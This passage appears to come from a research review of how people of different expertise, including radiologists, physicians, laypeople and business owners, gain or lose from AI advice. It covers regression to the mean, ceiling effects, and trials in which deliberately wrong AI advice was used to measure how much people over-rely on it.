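No study here isolates execution. The Kenyan experiment comes closest to isolating selection, but owners who chose well may also have had more money or better suppliers. To separate selection from execution, researchers would have to give strong and weak performers the same suggestion and compare how well they carried it out.

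### Which tasks favour this view

AI advice hurt the weakest business owners in Kenya, but the weakest customer-support agents gained the most from it. Otis and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the quality of the suggestions varies. Suppose an owner receives five suggestions: two would raise profits by 10%, one would change nothing, and two would cut profits by 10%. An owner who selects well gains 10%, one who selects at random gains nothing on average, and one who is drawn to the harmful ideas loses 10%. If all five would raise profits by 5%, every owner gains 5% regardless of judgement.

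AI suggestions vary more in usefulness when a task is open-ended. A support agent has one customer's question to answer, and most sensible replies will do. A shop owner must first decide which problem to work on, and the right answer depends on rents, neighbours and customers, which the AI has no information about unless the owner describes them.

The tasks also differ in how much they leave to the user. As a rough model, multiply the improvement that a user could get from perfect use of the AI by the share that survives each of the three steps. Take a weak performer who could gain 30 points and keeps 60% of the benefit at each step, and a strong performer who could gain 10 points and keeps 90%:

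| What the user has to do | Weak performer's gain | Strong performer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ask, select and execute | 30 × 0.6³ = 6.5 | 10 × 0.9³ = 7.3 |
| Execute only | 30 × 0.6 = 18 | 10 × 0.9 = 9 |

The strong performer gains slightly more when users have to do everything themselves, despite having a third as much room for improvement. If the software does the asking and selecting, the weak performer gains twice as much. Customer support was close to the second case, because the software drew its suggestions from the customer's chat and agents could send them unchanged. The model leaves out the harm from bad suggestions, which would further reduce the weak performer's gain in the first case and could turn it into a loss, as seems to have happened in Kenya.

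Quick feedback should also favour weak performers. A programmer with automatic tests can try a suggestion and discard it within minutes if it fails, even without being able to judge it in advance. A shop owner may need weeks to learn whether a price cut worked, and will already have lost money if it didn't.

Ma and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that AI narrows skill differences when people have little time and widens them when time is unlimited. That fits their own experiment, in which most experts couldn't both check the work and finish it in 30 minutes. With several days, the experts might have found the circular flaw, but many novices would still not have known to look for it.

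Better AI could change which of these conditions apply. It can already do part of the asking by questioning the user, and Otis and colleagues propose giving it a business's accounts and other data so that it can filter out generic advice that doesn't fit. With data on the shop's margins, AI might never suggest a price cut the owner couldn't afford. It would be harder for AI to take over the milk seller's task of finding a yoghurt supplier who delivers on time.

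## Whether expertise predicts who gains

Yu and colleagues did not find that the effect of AI advice shrank or grew with skill among radiologists reading chest X-rays. Their results therefore don't support the idea that advice helps weak performers most, or the idea that it helps skilled people more because they can judge it.

### The chest X-ray study

In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. Yu and colleagues used the data to examine whether some radiologists had gained while others had lost. They analysed 140 radiologists, 324 past patients and 15 findings, such as fluid around the lung, a collapsed lung or a broken rib. The radiologists gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each finding, and in the assisted readings they could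 also see the AI's probabilities.

The experiment had two designs. In one, 107 radiologists each read 60 cases once, 30 with AI and 30 without. They couldn't remember a case from an earlier reading, but the cases a radiologist read with AI might have been harder or easier than those read without it. In the other, 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital group read the same 60 cases four times: with neither AI nor the patient's clinical history, with each alone, and with both. They waited two weeks between sessions so that they would forget the cases.

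Five chest specialists had also estimated each probability, and their average served as the correct answer. If the specialists' average was 95 and a radiologist answered 80, the error was 15 points. After an adjustment that pulled noisy individual estimates towards the average, the effect of assistance on individual radiologists ranged from −1.295 points (a larger error with AI) to +1.440 points (a smaller one). These effects are small on a 100-point scale, but the radiologists' average errors without AI were only about 6 to 14 points. The effects ranged much more widely, from −8.9 to +5.6 points, when radiologists judged whether the X-ray was abnormal at all.

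Yu and colleagues tested whether years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology or previous use of AI tools predicted which radiologists would gain, and none did. A model that combined all three did no better. The radiologists it expected to gain more improved by 0.070 points, while those it expected to gain less improved by 0.091. The effects did differ enough to be worth predicting. When Yu and colleagues divided the radiologists by their actual effects, the upper half gained 0.472 points and the lower half lost 0.357.

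Unassisted error was also a poor predictor of how much a radiologist gained from AI. Radiologists who made larger errors alone gained slightly more, but the relationship was indistinguishable from zero. The radiologists who were better without AI were still better when everyone had it.

The AI's error was a much better predictor. When the AI was within 20 points of the correct answer, the radiologists' error fell by 0.68 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by 16.8 points, though this happened in only 371 readings. Predictions that were too low did less harm than those that were too high by the same amount. Some of the pattern may come from the cases themselves, because Yu and colleagues used the AI's real predictions rather than planting errors at random. The pattern also ran the other way for two of the 15 findings. A hospital can't use this result to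 choose which doctors should get AI, because the effect depends on whether the AI is right about a given patient.

### How bad luck can look like a gain

Earlier studies often reported that weaker readers gain more from AI. Yu and colleagues showed that they could get this result from their own data by making the simple mistake of using the same readings to measure both a radiologist's skill and the effect of the AI.

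Suppose radiologists A and B are equally skilled, with a usual error of 10 points, and the AI makes no difference to either. Each reads 20 cases without AI and later rereads them with it. In the unassisted round, A has a bad day and misjudges a few of the first ten cases.

| | Radiologist A | Radiologist B |
|---|---|---|
| Error without AI, cases 1–10 | 18 | 10 |
| Error without AI, cases 11–20 | 10 | 10 |
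| Error without AI, all 20 cases | 14 | 10 |
| Error with AI, all 20 cases | 10 | 10 |

Over all 20 cases, A's score rises 4 points with the AI only because A's first score was unusually low. This makes A look like a weaker reader whom the AI helped, while B gains nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An unusually bad score is often partly bad luck, so a person's next score tends to be closer to their average. A reader whose first score was lucky would look strong and then appear to be harmed by the AI.

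The size of the illusion depends on how much of the variation in scores is luck. If the AI helps everyone equally, then:

apparent extra gain per point of unassisted error = variance from luck / (variance from skill + variance from luck)

If skill makes no difference to the true gain and luck accounts for 30% of the variance in measured error, a reader whose measured error is 10 points higher than another's will appear to gain 3 points more on average.

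Split sampling removes the illusion by measuring skill on one set of cases and the effect of the AI on another. If researchers measure skill on cases 1–10 and the effect on cases 11–20, A still looks weaker than B, but neither appears to gain anything. If A's bad luck had fallen on cases 11–20 instead, A would have looked as skilled as B and appeared to gain 8 points. Bad luck on any one case can make a reader look weak or create a false gain, but not both, so across many readers it doesn't link low skill to large gains.

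Yu and colleagues used a form of split sampling that makes fuller use of the data, taking one case at a time and measuring the radiologist's skill on all the others. In the naive analysis, which they ran for comparison, each extra point of unassisted error went with 0.357 points of extra improvement, a highly significant result. With split sampling, the relationship was no longer significant. The radiologists with the smallest unassisted errors appeared to lose 1.15 points from AI in the naive analysis, but only 0.25 points with split sampling.

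The method assumes that luck on one case is independent of luck on the next. A radiologist who slept badly may read every case worse that day, and splitting the cases does not correct for that. This was less of a problem in the Vietnamese group, because each session mixed cases with and without AI, so a tired radiologist would probably have done worse on both.

### Which earlier claims are exposed

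A comparison group also protects against this mistake. Weak performers without AI recover from bad luck too, so researchers can subtract their recovery from the improvement of weak performers with AI. But this works only if the two groups are alike. According to *COCHLEA*, four studies of cochlear implants, which restore some hearing, reported that patients with the lowest cognitive scores before surgery improved most afterwards. Only one of the studies had an untreated group, and everyone in it had normal hearing, unlike the patients.

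The Kenyan business experiment is protected against regression to the mean. The customer-support study is too, but less well, because managers chose which agents got the assistant first. Regression to the mean is therefore unlikely to explain why the two studies found different results for weak performers.

Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, used both protections. They asked 732 Americans, recruited online, to judge from 160 photographs whether people were over 21, and randomly assigned 493 of them to see an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. They measured everyone's skill on the photographs without AI and the effect of assistance on the others. AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points on average, and by about 1.6 points less for each standard deviation of extra skill, so among laypeople doing this task, the weaker ones did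 gain more. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of participants working alone, so most of them would have gained from following it every time.

Another way to avoid regression to the mean is to measure expertise by something that bad luck on the task cannot change, such as education. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina and classed them by whether they had completed more than half of a university or other post-school course. Participants read an email from an imaginary boss, worked out what was going wrong in a business and wrote a reply. A randomly chosen group had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. The more educated participants scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated without the assistant, but only 0.139 higher with it, because the less educated gained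 1.242 standard deviations from it and the more educated 0.834. Education is an imperfect measure of expertise, though, since someone with less of it may be very good at solving business problems.

Other results are more doubtful. Berger and colleagues sorted people in five datasets into thirds by their unassisted accuracy, then measured their accuracy on the same cases with advice. People who had been unlucky without advice were more likely to land in the bottom third and then appear to improve. The data are therefore a poor guide to which third gains most from advice, although this doesn't undermine the paper's main comparison of two ways of combining human and AI judgements. The same doubt applies to the results for two radiologists who assessed lung tumours. *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model* suggests that the stronger one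 had little room to improve, but the same pattern would appear if the other had done badly by chance without assistance.

In *Generative AI–Assisted Simulation Training Is Associated with Higher Post-Intervention Diagnostic Communication Scores*, students with the lowest scores before training improved most. The paper cautions against concluding that the training helped these students more than the others, partly because of regression to the mean.

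### Floors and ceilings

Grouping doctors by job title or years of experience avoids regression to the mean, but the best of them can still score so close to the maximum that the test can't measure much improvement, which is called a ceiling effect. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers found 69% of aneurysms (weak, bulging spots in an artery) without AI and all of them with it. Moderately experienced readers found 97% either way, and very experienced readers went from 94% to 97%. The inexperienced readers clearly benefited, although they may also have raised more false alarms. The more experienced readers had few aneurysms left to find, so the test can't show whether AI would help them with harder scans.

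A floor effect is the opposite problem. If a task is so hard that laypeople fail it with or without AI, experts will seem to gain more because only they can score at all. People near the bottom of the scale also have few right answers to lose, so their scores may not show the harm that bad advice would do them on other tasks.

A ceiling cannot explain every small gain among experts. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* compares three grades of doctor in Singapore, and even the consultants missed nearly a third of cancers without AI:

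| Readers | Cancers found without AI | With AI | Gain in points | Share of misses removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior residents | 56.9% | 61.6% | 4.7 | 11% |
| Senior residents | 55.4% | 64.1% | 8.7 | 20% |
| Consultants | 68.5% | 70.5% | 2.0 | 6% |

The consultants gained little, although they had plenty of room to improve. Their result is imprecise, with a confidence interval from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 6.4, so their true gain could be as large as the junior residents'. The senior residents gained more than the junior ones, which doesn't fit the simple rule that less experience means a larger benefit.

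Reviews of medical imaging mostly report larger gains for less experienced readers. In *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, trainees and non-specialists improved most. The evidence is often weaker than the number of studies suggests. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* found the same tendency across several studies, but many of them had only one reader at a given experience level. For lung nodules, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* reports gains of 17.4 points for junior readers and 11 for senior ones. The senior figure comes from a single study, and studies defined "junior" differently, so the review warns against treating the gap as evidence that juniors benefit more.

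The chest X-ray study also had a ceiling effect. Many of the 15 findings are rare, and radiologists are nearly always right to say that a rare finding is absent. An average over all 15 therefore includes many easy judgments, where neither skill nor AI can make much difference.

### A larger sample of the same radiologists

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed the chest X-ray data from all 227 eligible radiologists, including 35 who had read each case without AI and then reviewed it with AI. Martin counted an answer as right if it fell on the same side of 50% as the specialists' average. By this measure, accuracy rose from 90.1% to 90.6% with AI. Less accurate radiologists gained more, but this pattern narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

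The relationship became clearer when Martin also considered calibration, how closely a person's confidence matches their accuracy. A well-calibrated radiologist who is 90% confident on average is right about 90% of the time. Among radiologists with similar calibration, those whose accuracy was one standard deviation lower improved by 0.69 percentage points more. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better improved by 0.49 points more. Both results were significant.

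Caplin and colleagues, including Martin, found the same two relationships among laypeople in the photograph experiment. Weaker participants also tended to be worse calibrated. They had more mistakes to correct but were less aware of needing help, so poor calibration offset part of the advantage of having more room to improve. Most participants were overconfident, so for them better calibration at the same level of skill meant lower confidence, which is useful when the AI is better than nearly everyone. The less confident participants did worse when the AI was wrong, so with a weaker AI their lower confidence might have done them more harm than good.

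Martin's results weaken but do not overturn the claim that skill does not predict who gains. The analysis was not planned in advance, and the calibration result lost significance in several reasonable variations, such as giving every radiologist equal weight. Neither relationship was significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists, who may be the ones Yu and colleagues studied, although Martin does not treat the match as verified. But the association with accuracy kept the same direction in every variation, which suggests the original study may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

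### What a study of radiologists can show

The participants were all qualified radiologists, so their skill varied much less than that of chatbot users. In the simple model where everyone follows contrary advice at the same rate f, the gain is f multiplied by the difference between the AI's accuracy and the user's. If f is 30%, the gains of two radiologists whose accuracy differs by 4 points should differ by only 1.2 points, which differences in how people use advice could easily obscure. The gains of a radiologist and a layperson whose accuracy differs by 30 points should differ by 9 points. The study therefore gives hospitals a reason not to allocate AI to radiologists by seniority, but it provides little evidence about whether professionals or laypeople gain more.

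*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a regularly updated meta-analysis of people working with AI, reports that the best predictor of improvement across experiments is whether the AI or the human does better alone. People gained much more from AI that outperformed them. These results are averages for whole experiments, so skill could still be a poor predictor of who gains within a group of similar professionals.

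The AI in the chest X-ray study was also much simpler than current systems. It gave 15 probabilities without explanations, and the radiologists could not ask it questions. With a system that explains itself, medical knowledge might matter more, because a doctor could check the reasoning. Skills that have little to do with medicine might also matter more. Riedl and Weidmann (*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, 2025) studied 667 people and found that the ability to work with AI was distinct from the ability to solve problems alone. People who were better at understanding others' perspectives did better with AI, but not when working alone.

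Because no reliable predictor of who gains is available, Yu and colleagues recommend testing each radiologist with and without the AI on realistic cases before deciding whether to provide it. Such a test needs many cases. Radiologists in the main design read only 30 with the AI and 30 without. If a hospital relied on so few cases and withdrew the AI from everyone who seemed to do worse with it, some radiologists would lose it because they had been lucky in the unassisted round.

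## Who notices when the advice is wrong

If AI advice mainly helps people who can judge it, those people should be harmed less than others when the advice is wrong. Most trials test this badly because their AI makes few mistakes and the researchers don't control which cases it gets wrong. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) set the AI's error rate in *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*, the published version of the skin-disease study with the misdiagnosed mole. They tested 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians and concluded that wrong advice misled the laypeople but not the physicians. The detailed figures, in the 2025 preprint, support the conclusion about laypeople better than the one about physicians.

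### Laypeople judging moles

Xu and colleagues recruited the laypeople online in spring 2024 and taught them the textbook warning signs of melanoma. The participants then judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about 10 of the 12, close to its real accuracy.

Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. One group saw nothing else. A second also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, and a third saw similar photographs with the same diagnosis. The fourth read a short explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. The researchers gave GPT-4V the photograph and the diagnostic AI's prediction, right or wrong, and asked it to justify the prediction to a layperson. Although they told it to list only signs it was certain of, it still produced plausible reasons for wrong predictions.

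In half of the conditions, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's prediction, while in the others they saw it from the start. The before-and-after figures therefore come only from people who answered first, whose accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with AI.

The table shows how many percentage points laypeople gained when the AI was right and lost when it was wrong. The calculated average uses the formula for the average effect, with the AI's accuracy set at 83.3%.

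| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | Calculated average | Reported average | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.7 | +4.8 | 62.9% |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.4 | +5.5 | 61.7% |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | +6.3 | 60.9% |
| Language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | +7.7 | 61.2% |

The calculated and reported averages agree to within a tenth of a point. In every row, a wrong prediction did more harm than a right one did good, and laypeople gained overall only because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a co-author of the study, made the same point to Zewe: "We were just able to train very good AI models for this setting."

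With the language-model explanation, right advice helped laypeople more and wrong advice hurt them more, but they became little better at telling the two apart. The gap between their accuracy with right advice and with wrong advice widened by 34.5 points when they read an explanation, compared with 23.2 points when they saw only the prediction. Gains and losses grew in nearly the same proportion, so the break-even accuracy barely changed. If laypeople reacted the same way to an AI that was right 95% of the time, the explanation would raise their average gain from 7.4 to 11.7 points. With an AI that was right half the time, it would increase their average loss from 3 to 3.9 points.

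By this count, the explanation is better than the bare prediction whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time, which includes any AI accurate enough to be worth using. But if losing a right answer does five times as much harm as correcting a wrong one does good, both kinds of advice leave laypeople worse off when the AI is right 83.3% of the time, and the explanation is the worse of the two.

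Missing a melanoma is usually worse than worrying about a harmless mole, so it is reasonable to weight the two errors unequally. The AI helped laypeople avoid some false alarms, raising their accuracy on harmless moles by 11.1 points. It did not detectably help them find melanomas, where their accuracy rose by 0.5 points.

The difference between the explanation and the bare prediction is also less certain than it looks in the table. Each cell for wrong advice is based on roughly 160 judgements, since about 80 people per group answered first and each saw two wrong predictions. The extra gain when the AI was right and the extra loss when it was wrong were not statistically significant separately, but they were together. This supports the claim that explanations made people's accuracy depend more on the AI's.

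Even poor explanations could persuade people. Three dermatologists rated the heat maps, similar photographs and written explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the prediction was right but the explanation was rated low, written explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by 9 to 12 points more than heat maps or similar photographs did. This helped because the predictions were right, but it suggests that people were responding to something other than the quality of the reasons.

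Even so, few of these laypeople can have followed the AI every time. Under Berger and colleagues' model, the figures imply that readers of the written explanations switched to the AI's answer in about 44% of cases where it was right and they were wrong, and in about 30% of cases where it was wrong and they were right. This assumes that they were initially as accurate on the photographs the AI got wrong as on those it got right. If people also tended to get the AI's missed photographs wrong, they had fewer right answers to lose, and they gave up those answers for the AI's wrong ones more than 30% of the time.

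### Physicians diagnosing skin disease

The physicians, who had practised for six years on average, had a much harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. Most photographs showed one of four conditions: eczema, Lyme disease, a rash called pityriasis rosea, or a rare lymphoma of the skin. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. With it, their accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy changed by about two points at most, and Xu and colleagues concluded that the physicians had relied on their own training.

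Physicians who are right only 11.5% of the time have few correct answers for wrong advice to overturn. About 77 physicians answered before seeing the AI's prediction, and each saw two or three wrong predictions, for around 190 judgements in total. At their usual accuracy, they would have got about 22 of these right before seeing the AI's answer. If they had then abandoned 30% of those right answers, the rate estimated for laypeople with written explanations, they would have lost six or seven, and their accuracy would have fallen by 3.5 points. A study of this size could easily miss a drop that small. The photographs that fooled the AI may also have been harder than average, in which case the physicians would have had even fewer right answers to abandon.

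Naming a skin disease from one photograph, without examining the patient or knowing their history, is difficult for anyone, so the low score does not mean that these were poor physicians. Lutton (2026) reports a different trial in which people searching the web named the condition correctly 7.9% of the time, people with an AI tool 22.8%, and panels of dermatologists only 36.2%.

The physicians' results with correct advice also make it hard to conclude that they judged the AI well. The AI was correct about 79% of the time, but their first diagnosis with its help was correct only about 33% of the time. They must have passed over many correct suggestions or listed them second or third. Someone who rarely puts the AI's answer first will rarely be misled by it, even if they can't spot its mistakes.

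The AI was right 79% of the time because the researchers chose photographs to produce that rate. Its average accuracy across the four main diseases in testing was 48%, so the physicians' average gain is weak evidence of what the same AI would do for them in a clinic.

The laypeople and physicians did different tasks, so comparing their losses cannot show what medical training contributed. The study with the task closest to the laypeople's is *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, in which 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with AI advice alone and 82.7% when the advice came with explanations. That 2.8-point gain is almost the same as the 2.9 points that written explanations added for laypeople, though 20 of the dermatologists did worse with explanations. These average gains can't show whether dermatologists and laypeople reacted differently to wrong advice.

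### Physicians compared with medical students

The study's best evidence that expertise is protective comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues also classed people as deferential if they were right only on photographs where the AI was right. After adjustment for other traits, the share of deferential people was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (confidence interval 0.4 to 13 points), and 7.3 points lower among people with more knowledge of skin disease.

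This measure of deference also picks up lack of skill. The set contained only two or three photographs with wrong AI predictions. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each photograph correctly would have roughly a three-in-four chance of getting all of those wrong, and so of being counted as deferential. If physicians were more accurate without AI than students were, fewer physicians would have met the definition even if both groups followed advice equally often.

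People who did better on a short test of reasoning puzzles were also less likely to be deferential. Each extra point on the test was associated with a 4.4-percentage-point lower share of deferential people, so two extra points were associated with as large a difference as being a physician. The puzzles weren't about medicine; one was to work out how long 50 printers would take to print 50 pages if ten printers print ten pages in ten seconds. People who question their own first answer may also be more likely to question the AI's.

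In the preprint's figures, resistance to wrong advice does not rise steadily with clinical experience, although Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university account of the study, says it grows directly with experience. People with 10 to 20 years of experience were less deferential than those with one to three years, but neither those with 5 to 10 years nor those with more than 20 differed significantly from the one-to-three-year group. Few participants had more than 20 years of experience, so the study is weak evidence about the most senior physicians.

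The two groups differed most clearly in how well their confidence tracked their accuracy. When the AI was wrong, written explanations weakened this link among laypeople but strengthened it among physicians. For physicians, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. Physicians who could tell when they were likely to be wrong could ask for a second opinion, even if they could not name the disease themselves.

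### Whether deferential users start out weaker

Xu told Zewe that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the most likely to be led astray by it. The evidence is that laypeople who deferred to the AI had judged 65.8% of the photographs correctly before seeing its advice, compared with 72.5% for the rest, a gap of 6.7 points.

The way the study formed these groups could produce such a gap even if everyone were equally skilled. The study labelled laypeople deferential if their final answers were wrong on both of the photographs that the AI got wrong. The easiest way to avoid that label was to judge one of them correctly at the start, and both photographs also counted towards the starting score.

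Suppose every layperson has a 70% chance of judging any photograph correctly, and gives up a right answer in a quarter of the cases where the AI contradicts it. By chance, some will end up wrong on both of the photographs that fooled the AI, and so be classed as deferential. Before seeing the advice, this group will have got 0.74 of the two right on average, compared with 1.59 for everyone else. That difference of about 0.86 photographs is 7.1% of a set of twelve, so the deferential group appears to start about 7 percentage points less accurate, although everyone is equally skilled. If the two photographs are harder, with a 50% chance of a right first answer, and wrong advice still lowers accuracy by 17.5 points, the false gap is 7.4 points.

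The reported gap is therefore about the size that chance would produce. Adjusting for age, gender and other traits raised it to 8.2 points but did not remove the problem. Deferential physicians started 19.4 points behind other physicians, and the same problem inflates that figure, though it probably doesn't explain all of it. As with the false gains from regression to the mean, the remedy is to use separate cases for the two measurements. Here, that means comparing the groups' first answers only on photographs where the AI was right. Weaker users may still defer more, but the reported comparison gives little reason to think so.

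### Seeing the AI's answer first

Participants who saw the AI's prediction from the start gave an answer, then looked at the photograph again with the prediction hidden and could change their answer. Their final accuracy was about the same as that of people who answered alone and then saw the prediction. The difference was half a point for laypeople and two points for physicians, and neither was significant.

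Among laypeople, the share who were deferential was on average 8.4 points higher when the AI came first, but the difference was not significant for any of the four kinds of explanation. Among physicians with written explanations, the share was 19 points higher, which Columbia DBMI presents as a weak point in the protection expertise gives. Only about 38 physicians saw written explanations, about 19 in each order, so the increase amounts to three or four people. In the preprint's statistical test, order had no significant effect on physicians' deference.

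In the preprint's abstract, Xu and colleagues stated that showing the AI first led to worse outcomes for both groups when the AI was wrong. They are more cautious in the abstract of the *Nature Medicine* article, where they say only that this order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", meaning that people may stay too close to the first answer they see. They still report the contrast between laypeople and physicians there.

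### Errors on darker skin

Wrong advice can also harm some patients more than others. Without AI, laypeople were 3.3 points more accurate on light skin than on dark skin, and physicians 4.6 points. Xu and colleagues had trained their AI to perform about equally well on both. With its help, the gap narrowed to 1.7 points among laypeople and 2.9 among physicians.

The gap may have narrowed, but the study does not establish this. Among laypeople, the gap was significant before the AI advice but not afterwards, which is weaker evidence of narrowing than a significant change in the gap would be. A direct test of that change was not significant in either group.

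Xu and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Matthew Groh and colleagues, in which physicians' gap shrank by a similar amount with an AI that was right 84% of the time but grew with one that was right 47% of the time. They suggest that physicians may be more likely to accept wrong predictions on cases they find difficult, which for many include diseases on dark skin.

### Trials with planted errors

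Researchers can test resistance to wrong advice more directly by adding errors to it deliberately. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as ordinary medical references. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

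Physicians with error-free recommendations named the right diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with the flawed set, a difference of 18.3 points after adjustment. The second group also scored 14 points lower, after adjustment, on a broader measure of diagnostic reasoning that included the evidence they gave and the next steps they proposed. Physicians could ignore ChatGPT, and only about 70% in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

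These averages include three cases in which both groups received good advice. If all the harm came from the other three, the errors lowered accuracy on those cases by about 29 points using the raw figures, or 37 using the adjusted ones. Among laypeople who read written explanations about moles, the comparable gap between accuracy with right advice and accuracy with wrong advice was 34.5 points. The tasks were too different for a close comparison, but these figures make it hard to believe that physicians are immune to wrong advice.

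The scores of the physicians in this trial could fall much further than those of the physicians diagnosing skin disease from photographs, which may be the main reason the two studies seem to disagree. Qazi and colleagues had no group without AI, so part of the difference may be the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. They also had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course might have helped a good deal or not at all, but it clearly did not remove the problem. A newer model would make fewer errors than the three in six planted here, so the harm per flawed case is more informative than the overall average.

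Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a similar test on novices. They gave 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam to 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main hospital training. A third of the students saw no explanation, a third saw correct AI explanations, and a third saw misleading ones that often used true premises to support a false conclusion (Solan, 2026, *Study*).

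| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Wrong answers that matched the one the misleading explanation promoted | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Average confidence (on a 3-point scale) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

When students saw a misleading explanation, they chose the option it promoted about 64% of the time, compared with about 20% for students who saw no explanation. Correct and misleading explanations raised students' confidence by almost the same amount. With correct explanations, students were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but with misleading explanations there was no such difference.

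Oddly, correct explanations hardly helped. If students had simply deferred to the AI, they would have followed correct explanations as readily as misleading ones, and scored well when the explanations were correct. Perhaps the misleading explanations pointed more clearly to one option. The questions were also extremely hard for these students, who scored about 20% without help, roughly what guessing among five options would give. A gain of 2 points from correct explanations and a loss of 12 from misleading ones imply that the AI would have to be right 86% of the time for students to break even, but the gain is too uncertain for that figure to mean much.

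Ong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* that this was an artificial test, with no senior doctor to supervise the students. Beginners do much better with accurate AI in ordinary work. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, AI led inexperienced residents looking for broken bones in children's X-rays to correct their diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and to abandon a right one in 1.5%. The residents were already right about 87% of the time, so they gave up fewer than one in fifty of their right answers.

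Unlike the two later planted-error trials, *Automation Bias in Mammography* by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) compared people at different levels of experience. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays for signs of cancer and showed them suggested grades that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were right, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all chose the correct grade about 80% of the time. When the suggestions were wrong, they did so about 20%, 25% and 45% of the time respectively. Since all three groups did equally well with right suggestions, a difference in general accuracy probably doesn't explain the gap. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice much better than the others, but still gave the wrong grade more often than the right one.

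### What expertise protects against

Having a diagnosis already in mind helps experts resist wrong advice, but they can't do this for cases outside their knowledge. A physician who doesn't recognise a rash has no diagnosis to compare with the AI's, and may depend on its explanation as much as a patient would. If physicians mostly consult an AI when they are unsure, as seems likely, they will often ask it about the cases where they are least able to notice an error.

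Experts also have more right answers to lose. A layperson who is right 70% of the time and follows 30% of the wrong advice that contradicts them loses 21 percentage points of accuracy. An expert who is right 90% of the time must follow under 23% of such advice to lose less. The expert may still be far more accurate than the layperson, but to keep the loss small, they need to be considerably more sceptical as well as more knowledgeable.

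Some AI errors are easy to notice without training. Xu and colleagues found that people tended to outperform the AI when a photograph contained something unexpected or the disease looked unusual, while the AI did better when the signs were subtle. Errors backed by a good argument are harder to catch. In the students' trial, 82% of students chose the wrong option when given the most persuasive explanations for it, and 42% did when given less persuasive ones. Solan reports that 18% and 23% of students chose those same options without explanations, so the persuasive explanations did not succeed merely because the wrong options were already tempting.

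Expertise seems to reduce over-reliance by a useful but limited amount. Among the mammogram readers, the least experienced were about 60 percentage points less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong than when it was right, compared with about 37 points for the most experienced. The comparison of physicians with students shows a smaller and less certain difference in the same direction. A hospital that relies on a senior doctor to catch the AI's mistakes should expect the doctor to catch more than a trainee would, but still miss a substantial share of the plausible-looking ones.

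## When experts disregard advice that is right

The scepticism that protects experts from wrong advice also makes them reject some right advice, which does more harm as AI improves. The invented sceptical expert, for example, follows only half of the right advice that contradicts their own answer. Over 1,000 cases with an AI that is right half the time, this expert rejects the AI's right answer and stays wrong in 50 cases, and gives up a right answer for a wrong one in 40. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same expert stays wrong in 90 such cases and gives up a right answer in only 8.

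The dermatology physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues showed a similar imbalance. In 171 cases the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right, and in 61 of those the physician did not adopt the AI's answer. The physicians changed a right answer to a wrong one only 23 times.

### How radiologists weigh an AI prediction

In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its predictions, their probabilities were about 18% closer to the AI's, but their performance did not improve on average. A statistical formula that combined each radiologist's unassisted answer with the AI's prediction did better than the AI alone. The radiologists' answers therefore contained useful information that the AI's predictions lacked, but the radiologists lost the benefit when they combined the two themselves.

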